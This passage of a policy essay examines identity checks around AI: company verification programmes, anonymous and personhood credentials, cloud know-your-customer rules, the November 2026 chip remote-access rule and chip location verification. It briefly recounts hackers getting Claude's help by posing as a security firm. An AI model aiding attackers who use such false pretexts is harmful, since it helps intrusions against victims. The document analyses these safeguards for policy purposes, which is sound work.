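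American AI companies have introduced identity checks voluntarily, mostly for customers who want capabilities that could do harm. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government document to use certain models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's software monitors for requests that look like hacking and may move the customer to a less capable model, but a security researcher can regain full access by proving her identity. A company can apply for a whole team. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 also describes a programme that gives vetted life-science institutions a less restricted version of the model.

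Anthropic has similar arrangements. When it added filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted users with legitimate scientific work. In April 2026 it opened a verification programme for security professionals whose work its cyber filters would otherwise block. It also began asking some Claude users for a photo of an identity document and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, processes these images.

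These checks affect far fewer people than a law like China's, and a customer who refuses can still use the ordinary product. But the companies decide which capabilities require identification and can add to the list without asking anyone. There is little public evidence on whether the checks reduce misuse. They also rely on documents, which determined groups can obtain. North Korean operatives have repeatedly used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, some of which had interviewed them by video.

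### How to prove an age without giving a name

A website that only has to check whether someone is an adult doesn't need her name, and cryptography can let her prove that she is an adult without revealing it. David Chaum proposed the basic idea, known as anonymous credentials, in 1985. For example, Mara, who is 34, could use such a credential to access an adults-only chatbot without giving her name.

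1. Mara shows her passport once to an issuer, such as a national identity office. Her phone creates a secret key that stays in a protected chip.
2. The issuer signs a credential that contains the statement "over 18" and is tied to that key. Only the issuer's private key can produce this signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.
3. When Mara opens the chatbot, its website sends her phone a new random number.
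4. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that she has a credential with a valid signature, that the credential says "over 18" and that her phone holds the key tied to it. The random number goes into the proof, so nobody can record the reply and use it again.
5. The website checks the proof with the issuer's public key. It never sees the credential, the signature, her name or her date of birth.

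A person can prove that they know a secret number without revealing it, using a method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989. In this small example, powers are compared by their remainders after division by 23. Mara's secret is 7, and she has published 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. To prove that she knows the secret, she picks another secret number at random, say 4, and sends the website 2⁴ = 16. The website replies with a random challenge, say 3. Mara multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so she can subtract 22 and send 3. The website then checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 8, so it accepts her proof.

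An impostor who didn't know the 7 could prepare a correct reply only by guessing the challenge in advance. The website can't work out the 7 from the reply, because the random 4 disguises it. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers with dozens of digits or more. An anonymous credential applies the same kind of proof to the issuer's signature, because websites could recognise Mara by a published number such as 13.

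| How Mara proves she is an adult | What the website learns | Can the issuer and website identify her by comparing records? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads her passport | Her name, birth date, photograph and document number | They don't need to; the website already has her name |
| Shows a single-use signed token that says "over 18" | That she is over 18 | Yes, if the issuer kept a copy of the token |
| Sends a zero-knowledge proof | That she is over 18 | Not from the proof |

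### What can still go wrong

The issuer still knows who has a credential, though it can't see where the holder uses it, and it can refuse to issue or renew one. If hackers steal the issuer's signing key, they can create credentials that falsely certify anyone as an adult until the issuer replaces the key. A website that trusts issuers in many countries also learns which country a visitor's credential came from, unless the proof hides it. If the country is small, the visitor could be one of fewer people.

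Mara's internet address, browser settings and payment card can each link her visits, even if her proof of age doesn't. Most chatbots also have accounts, so the company can link every conversation she has had while logged in. She may type her name into a conversation, which no proof of age can prevent.

Sharing is harder to prevent because the proofs are private. An adult could lend his phone to his daughter, or run a server that supplies proofs to thousands of strangers. If websites can't tell whether two proofs came from the same person, nobody will notice. Tying the key to a chip in the phone makes copying difficult but doesn't stop lending. A stronger remedy is for the phone to compute a pseudonym from the secret key and the website's name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, but it stays the same at every visit, so the website can limit how often it appears. This gives up some privacy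 because each website can link one person's visits.

Some people can't get a credential. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Others have a document but no modern phone with a protected chip. This is an inconvenience when people can do without the service, but if employers and schools expect everyone to use AI, people without credentials would be excluded, and any compulsory scheme would need to offer an alternative, such as a code that they can collect in person.

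The European Union is testing many of these ideas in an age-verification app. The European Commission published a first version in July 2025 for several member states to adapt, mainly so that adults could access pornography and similar services without identifying themselves. A user proves her age to the app once, for instance with a national digital identity or a passport, and the app then sends websites only confirmation that she is above the age limit. The law doesn't require people to use the app before they talk to a chatbot.

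The app's first versions relied on batches of signed tokens, each meant for a single use, although the Commission planned to add zero-knowledge proofs. Two websites that received different tokens could not match them, but an issuer that kept copies could work with a website to identify the user, as in the second row of the table. In April 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the app was technically ready. Within days the security consultant Paul Moore reported that someone with access to the phone's files could reset the app's PIN and use the owner's proof of age. Programmers can fix that flaw, which was in ordinary software rather than the cryptography, but it shows that an app can be insecure even when its mathematical design is sound.

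### Proving that a user is human

Another worry, which age credentials don't address, is that AI systems will open vast numbers of accounts and pass for people. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed that an issuer give each person one credential after a check that software can't pass, such as attending in person. The holder could then prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing which one. Each website would see a single pseudonym for her, used only there, so she could not easily open many accounts on it, and neither websites nor the issuer could track her across services.

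The proposal assumes that an AI can't turn up at an office in a human body or break modern cryptography, which is reasonable for now. The credential limits each person to one account for each issuer that the website accepts. The proposal doesn't assume that a person is at the keyboard, and a holder could give her credential to an AI agent and let it post all day.

Such a credential would solve a problem that arose in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. A company could refuse a banned pseudonym without knowing whose it was. However, the company would have no name to give the police. One classifier error could also lock a user out of a service for good, so appeals would matter much more than they do today.

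Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, supports proof of personhood in principle but set out the main objections to it in a 2023 essay. He worried that a scheme could leak private data, exclude people who can't reach an enrolment point, put too much power in one organisation and fail if people steal, buy or rent credentials. World, a company Sam Altman co-founded that scans people's irises to issue a "World ID", has run into several of these problems. Journalists reported a black market in its credentials in China in 2023, and Kenya suspended its enrolment that August over privacy and security concerns. To avoid concentrating power, Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers. But each additional issuer lets a person hold another credential, so a website that accepts ten issuers may have to tolerate ten accounts per person.

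The more basic, social objection is that if websites begin to demand credentials, everyone will need an organisation's permission to count as a person online. Today people are presumed human unless they behave otherwise. A government that wants to silence a critic could pressure issuers to withdraw the critic's credential. No cryptographic design can remove that risk, because somebody must decide who gets a credential.

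### Should ordinary users stay anonymous?

The Cato Institute in effect argues for a presumption of privacy in ordinary AI use. It disputes each assumption that a know-your-customer rule depends on: that risky use can be identified, that other remedies are inadequate, that the information collected will help investigators, and that enforcement will follow. Cato thinks lawmakers haven't tested the alternatives, which include tougher penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security for likely victims.

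In Cato's best example, two people enter the same prompt, asking an AI to map a network's exposed services. One is testing a rural hospital's defences, and the other belongs to a gang that locks hospitals' computers for ransom. The company can't tell them apart by the prompt, so it must ask about the users. The honest tester will explain her work in detail, and the criminal will lie. Cato therefore expects identification rules to collect details from honest users rather than catch criminals. It also points out that the resulting records would show which firms are testing which systems and where the weak points are, which any attacker would want to know. Criminals can also avoid detection by spreading work across accounts and providers, much as people split cash deposits to avoid bank reports.

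Supporters of identity checks can use the same example. If the two prompts look the same, a company that knows nothing about its users must help both people or refuse both. Refusing the hospital's tester does harm, because she is trying to find the security hole before the gang does. A check lets the company help her and makes the criminal do more work. The GTG-1002 hackers gained Claude's help by claiming to work for a security firm, and Anthropic could have tested that claim by asking for proof. A state-backed group might have produced forged papers or a front company, but those take time to set up, leave traces and become useless once exposed, and many less capable criminals would not manage to produce them.

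Cato accepts part of this and considers identification sensible when a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. It disagrees about how widely to require checks beyond that group, and I think it has the stronger argument. The benefit of an identity check depends on how much harm one user can do, while the privacy risk grows with the number of people checked. Checking a few thousand security professionals before they receive a tool for finding unknown flaws protects a great deal and exposes few people. Checking hundreds of millions of people who want help with an essay or a rash protects almost nothing and would create a larger version of the Nate database.

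A reasonable rule would require identification only for dangerous capabilities, as the companies' cyber programmes do, and let people use the rest of the product anonymously. It would have to define those capabilities, because "cyber-related activity" could cover anything from writing an attack to installing a routine update. It would also work only while the dangerous capabilities are confined to companies' servers. Once an open-weight model can do the same job, criminals can download it without identifying themselves, and the checks will mostly identify people who choose to comply.

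## Must cloud companies know who rents their chips?

American law does not require cloud companies to verify the identity of everyone who rents their chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. Since 19 November 2026, a different rule has put pressure on data centres outside the United States to find out whether their customers belong to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that refuses to say whether it has such customers may be unable to buy advanced American chips.

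Both measures respond to the same gap in export controls, which lawmakers wrote with shipments in mind. A company that cannot legally buy a chip may still be able to rent one and use it over the internet without the chip crossing a border.

### A proposal for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks for customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim preferred these checks to a ban on renting to Chinese companies. A government cannot recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

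The checks would begin at a threshold of total computing operations (FLOP), initially set at about the number used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies could apply the threshold without looking at customers' data, because they already bill by the chip-hour. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so a customer who has used a million hours on such chips has performed at most 3.6 × 10²⁴. The company would track the running total and complete its checks before the customer reached the threshold.

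A customer above the threshold would supply its proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors. Its key staff and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it) would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The customer would also outline what it wanted the chips for.

The cloud company would keep most of this information private and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Some of the suggested warning signs are precise, such as appearing on a sanctions list, but others are much looser. For example, a European laboratory might match the profile because one of its directors has a post at a Chinese research institute, or because it sends large amounts of data to China.

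Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss small but dangerous models, and that a cloud company would struggle to check a customer's stated plans, particularly if confidential computing hid the customer's data. They suggest inferring the customer's purpose from the number of chips, how they are connected and the hours of use. This is only partly reliable, since running a popular model also takes many chips.

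Such a scheme would intrude only slightly on privacy. It would affect the owners and managers of firms that spend tens of millions of dollars on a project, who have already given most of these details to a bank.

### The 2024 proposal and the three-dollar server

The government's own proposal was far broader. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), published on 29 January by the Commerce Department's export control agency, combined two presidential orders with different aims (Crowell & Moring, 2024). The first concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers. Donald Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks in the SolarWinds attack. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added reporting on foreigners who train large AI models.

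The proposed identity checks had no minimum size, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. They would have applied to a student hosting a personal website as well as to an AI laboratory. The proposal covered any service, including free trials, that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. This included virtual private servers, which are slices of a shared machine that often cost a few dollars a month. The bureau also meant to include proxy services, which relay a user's traffic so that websites receive the proxy's internet address instead of the user's.

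Each provider would have needed a customer identification programme to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses for the account holder and any beneficial owner (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed a programme too. Providers would have had to certify their programmes to the department every year, and would have faced civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rules (Clifford Chance, 2024).

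The checks were meant for foreigners, but Americans could not have avoided them entirely. A company cannot tell whether a new customer is foreign without asking, and a foreign hacker would claim to live in the United States. Mondaq (2024) describes a duty to collect identifying information about "current and prospective customers", without limiting it to foreign ones. The proposal left companies some choice of method, so an American might not always have had to upload a passport, but a provider facing criminal penalties would have had good reason to ask for one. Nobody could have rented anonymously, because an anonymous customer cannot show that she is American.

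The reports on AI training were narrower. When a foreign customer arranged to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to tell the department how much computing power the run would use, when it would start and finish, what security the customer had, and whether it had been breached before. The government could also have used "special measures" to make a provider close an account or refuse to open one. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that these measures could apply to all customers from a foreign jurisdiction.

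### The arguments over the proposal, and what became of it

Supporters could cite SolarWinds as an example, and the idea had some backing in the industry. In 2023, Microsoft had called for identity checks on customers who use the most advanced AI infrastructure. Allison and Triolo, two technology policy consultants, said officials could defend the reports on training runs as narrowly targeted, since only a handful of foreign companies could afford such runs.

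They were less sure that the reports would be useful. A cloud company knows who pays the bill and how many chips are running, but it would have to rely on the customer to say how it tests its model for safety or whether anyone has stolen its data. They also expected trouble with allies. French AI experts had warned President Emmanuel Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The legal basis was also open to challenge, because both orders relied on a 1970s emergency-powers law that some scholars thought presidents were overusing.

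A determined criminal could have used a stolen identity to pass the checks, as with AI companies' own identity checks. A hacker could also have rented from a company outside the United States, and Kelley Drye (2024) reports that the department did not intend the checks to cover even the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. The checks might still have caught careless hackers or left investigators a useful trail.

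Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department hoped to issue a final rule by the end of that year. The proposal rested on two executive orders. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and with it the instruction to collect reports on training runs. His own 2021 order, which covers the identity checks, stayed in force, and a March 2025 notice on GovInfo, the government's document archive, continued the national emergency on which it rests. The department could therefore return to the identity checks without a new order, but the proposal is not binding unless it becomes a final rule.

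### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule now in force, which dates from October 2023, instead requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, but it did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there were serving Chinese customers. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that one operator, Singapore's Megaspeed, rented out chips in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting others to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November.

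In May 2025, the bureau had already told chip suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company trained models for Chinese firms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026, a rule on licensed chip sales to China required buyers to promise "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026).

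Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes much further. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once, on 19 November, while the public can still comment until 19 January 2027. Its central provision, section 744.24, requires a licence when these conditions are met:

1. Someone exports advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre in any foreign country, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within one.
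2. The data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules.
3. Those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. China, Russia and Iran are on the list.
4. The person making the transfer knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

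Officials decide applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. The bureau counts data centres that share work over a network ("linked data centres") as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a system across several buildings.

The rule also covers indirect access. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies if, for example, a data centre in Japan rents chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a client in Shanghai. The requirement can also apply after the chips are delivered. If an operator bought them for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, that change of use needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

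Operators who were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to these companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or face future export restrictions. Applying by then is not enough, so their business depends partly on how fast the bureau works. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule never defines "significant", although the bureau seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

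A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre passes the threshold with 758 H100s.

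A person who rents eight H100s for an experiment uses about 127,000 TPP, or 1 per cent of the threshold. Renting the 758 H100s needed to reach it would cost about $1.1 million a month at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. That would still be a modest cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Running at full speed, with each chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second, it would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the California, New York and Illinois laws begin to apply.

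As chips improve, it will also take fewer of them to pass the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough, or 223 of the B300. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

A data centre can need a licence even if no single customer reaches the threshold, because the threshold applies to the total number of chips it provides to customers from the listed countries. If 95 Chinese start-ups each rent one server with eight H100s, the data centre is providing them with 760 chips and needs a licence. An operator with thousands of chips therefore cannot ignore small customers unless it is sure that those from the listed countries together rent fewer chips than the threshold.

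### Who has to identify whom

The rule puts the main burden of proof on the chip supplier. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain information about the foreign data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to the bureau. Those checks must establish whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

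Suppose a Malaysian data centre orders 2,000 chips. The server maker asks who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. The data centre asks a German customer and learns that a Chinese investment fund holds a minority stake in it. This stake does not make the German company Chinese for licensing purposes, but the data centre has had to find out about it, and the server maker may pass the information to the US government, although the German company has never dealt with either of them.

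The rule does not require data centres to read customers' files or weaken their encryption, but one exemption gives them a reason to look more closely at what customers do. No licence is needed if the listed companies use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and the supplier reports this to the bureau. The software must do nothing else, and must not generate text, images or code. A data centre can write that into a contract, but it would have to inspect some of the customer's work to confirm it.

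This part of the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, since a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia might try to rent that many from an American provider instead. American providers have no general duty to check who their customers are, although the 2024 proposal would have covered these providers.

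| Scheme | Whose identity would the company check? | What triggers the check? | What does the government learn? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Very large customers, their managers and owners | Enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 | Details of high-risk customers | Researchers' proposal |
| Commerce Department, 2024 | Foreign customers; Americans would have to show that they were American | Opening almost any server account | Annual certifications and reports on foreign training runs | Proposed; no final rule apparent |
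| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Customers of foreign data centres, and their owners | A supply of chips that could take listed companies' access above 12 million TPP | Licence applications, and customer checks on request | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### Can the bureau regulate a service?

The legal dispute is over whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it. For years the bureau held that the export rules did not apply to such rentals, because a cloud provider ships nothing to its customer and sends no software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014.

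The new rule is meant to avoid the difficulty by regulating the chips. It treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law does cover. This works well when a server maker is about to ship hardware to a data centre that serves Chinese companies, because there is an ordinary export to license. It is much less convincing when the chips have been in the same data centre in Johor for two years and only the customer renting them has changed.

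The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already required a licence for chips bound for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It says that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". The claims are hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, on which a careful company could reasonably have relied. Nvidia has already said that it would stop selling to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

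Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau express power to license remote access and punish violations. The House of Representatives approved it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that current controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill. This helps the rule's opponents, because a court may ask why the bureau needed a new law in January if it already had the power, as it claimed in November.

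Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) agrees that the loophole is real but argues that the bill gives the Commerce Department too much discretion over foreigners who use ordinary cloud services. It proposes licensing large training runs and leaving most everyday use alone. In late November lawmakers were also trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips.

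### What banks' identity checks cost and catch

Banks have long checked their customers' identities. In the United States they must also examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions that financial firms spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells compliance products, so its estimate may be too high.

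The results look poor beside these sums. Ronald Pol estimated in a 2020 paper in *Policy Design and Practice* that the world's anti-money-laundering rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1 per cent of their proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. Europol, the EU's police agency, calculated in 2016 that European governments finally confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits, which is more than ten times Pol's figure but still very little.

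There are good objections to Pol's argument. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so any percentage of it is a rough guess. Counting confiscated money also leaves out crimes that the checks deterred and cases that bank records helped to solve. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and reported in 2020 that more than 72 per cent of their investigators had used banks' reports in their work. This shows that investigators find the reports helpful, but not that the reports are worth what they cost. Pol's evidence refutes the claim that identity checks take most of the profit out of crime, but it does not show that we would be no worse off without them.

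Congress made it a crime to split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, but some criminals hide behind companies instead. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up a company for them. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, although international standards required it. A Chinese company looking for chips could use such a firm to set up a customer in Dubai with no visible owner in China.

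Identity checks limited to large chip rentals are in some ways easier to enforce than banks' checks for money laundering. Money launderers hide among billions of ordinary payments, but few customers rent thousands of chips for months. A training run is also harder to split than a cash deposit, because the chips must constantly exchange results. A company that divides the work between two providers needs fast connections between them and loses efficiency. Running a finished model is easier to split, because separate data centres can answer separate users without exchanging anything.

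These advantages disappear if the rule covers every small server. The 2024 proposal would have copied the expensive part of the banking system, in which firms keep files on vast numbers of harmless people to find a few criminals. Egan and Heim's threshold would avoid most of that. The November rule falls in between. Its threshold is high enough to exclude individuals and most small data centres, but larger operators may have to screen all their customers to prove they are below it.

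### Who can see a cloud company's records

Once a cloud company collects identity records for one purpose, the government can obtain them for others. American investigators can get a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. They generally need a warrant for the contents of stored files. In national security cases, the FBI can demand some basic customer details with a national security letter, which it issues itself. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company must hand over data it controls even if the server is abroad. Export law also requires companies to keep records of controlled exports for five years and produce them when the Bureau of Industry and Security asks.

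Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) also lets the government order communications companies to help intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. When Americans write to a target, the agencies collect those messages too, and much of the controversy is about officials later searching for them without a warrant.

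In April 2024 Congress widened the list of companies that can receive such an order. The old definition covered telephone companies, email services and similar businesses, and the court had ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside it. The new definition adds any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from hotels, homes, restaurants and a few other places. As written, this includes a business that only rents out space and power for other people's servers. The Justice Department promised to use the change only for the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could abandon that policy without asking Congress.

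The 2024 law also set section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it, but it let surveillance under existing court approvals continue until those approvals ran out. The reach of the wider definition now depends on the terms of any renewal.

Identity checks and section 702 could reinforce each other. Section 702 lets the government target only foreigners abroad, and a verified customer file would help it decide whom it can target. The same file could also protect an American whom an analyst had mistaken for a foreigner. Foreign customers abroad get no such protection. Allison and Triolo expected memories of the Snowden revelations to affect how Europeans saw the American plans.

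They proposed that AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. Cloud companies would confirm that a customer had reported but would not routinely send details of foreign projects to the US government. The November rule could use a similar arrangement. An independent auditor could examine a data centre's customer list and certify that companies from the listed countries use less than 12 million TPP, so the chip supplier would receive a single number instead of information about the data centre's customers. A shell company could still deceive the auditor, just as it could deceive the supplier.

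## Can AI chips report where they are without becoming a surveillance tool?

An AI chip can show roughly where it is without revealing what anyone is computing on it. The usual method times how long the chip takes to answer a message, and the answer contains no customer data. Location checking becomes a surveillance tool if the manufacturer or the law adds features such as a register of every chip's user or reports on its workload. US congressional negotiators reportedly agreed in early December 2026 to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The Act would require a check for smuggling, but its latest published text does not require workload reports or remote shutdown. Nvidia already makes some foreign cloud companies install software that verifies where their chips are.

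### Why governments want to find the chips

Chinese companies generally cannot buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without an American licence, so smuggling them is very profitable. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, a rack of B300 chips costs about $600,000 outside China, and one reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. At those prices, a smuggler could spend $2 million a rack on bribes, false papers and shell companies and still make money.

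In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the value of the servers at around $2.5 billion. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), after the real servers had gone to China, the men allegedly set up non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to count. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

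Other cases involve smaller shipments or weaker evidence. Prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly sending chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

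In 2025, researchers writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records, but even the lower figure would fill several large computing clusters. If each of 140,000 chips performed a thousand trillion operations a second, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just over eight days at full speed.

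Location verification would not catch Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because those chips never leave their approved country.

### How signal delay limits the distance

The method depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
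3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A replica with a copied serial number fails because it does not have the key.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest possible distance between itself and the chip.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, because light covers about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit for a signal sent through fibre is about 1,000 km. The chip is probably closer still, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time.

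If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Several landmark servers can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this as triangulation.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer than the speed of light allows, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it. An accomplice near the server cannot reply in the chip's place without its key.

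That guarantee is weaker in practice. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use unused fibre lines and fast connections to get shorter delays than the system expects. The 1,000 km limit assumes that signals travel through ordinary fibre. A microwave link carries them at nearly the speed of light, so a chip 1,400 km away could appear to be within the limit. An attacker can also falsify the delay by taking over a landmark server, or extract a chip's key and use it to answer from another machine.

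A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one proves very little. If congestion delays a reply to Singapore by 40 milliseconds, the chip could be nearby or up to 6,000 km away, which is farther than Beijing. It is also hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied within about a millisecond, including the time it takes to sign the reply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

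Location checks would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Researchers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. But the check works only once a data centre has installed and connected the chip, so it cannot detect a theft from a warehouse until the chip fails to come online as expected. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline. The system therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond, such as an inspection after several missed checks.

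### What the owner gives away

Each reply shows that a particular chip is switched on and roughly where it is, and usually gives the internet address of its connection. It does not contain prompts, files or model parameters. If the server checks every few minutes, its operator can see when a company turns machines on and off. With sales records, the operator could also work out how many chips each company has at each site. That information would interest competitors and, in a war, an enemy choosing targets.

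Location reporting by AI chips mostly puts business secrets at risk, since ordinary people do not own racks of data-centre chips. A check could reveal less by running once a week at a random time and giving the government only a pass or fail result.

The stakes are much higher if a system does anything beyond reporting location. Reporting workloads would reveal to an outsider how heavily customers use a chip, what kind of job it is running or for whom. Remote disabling would let an outsider stop the chip. A related mechanism, geofencing, would make a chip restrict itself when it detects that it is in a forbidden country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also distinguishes between a regulator learning a chip's location and deciding what to do, and the chip responding on its own.

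### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the bill, H.R. 3447, in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). As introduced, it would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026.

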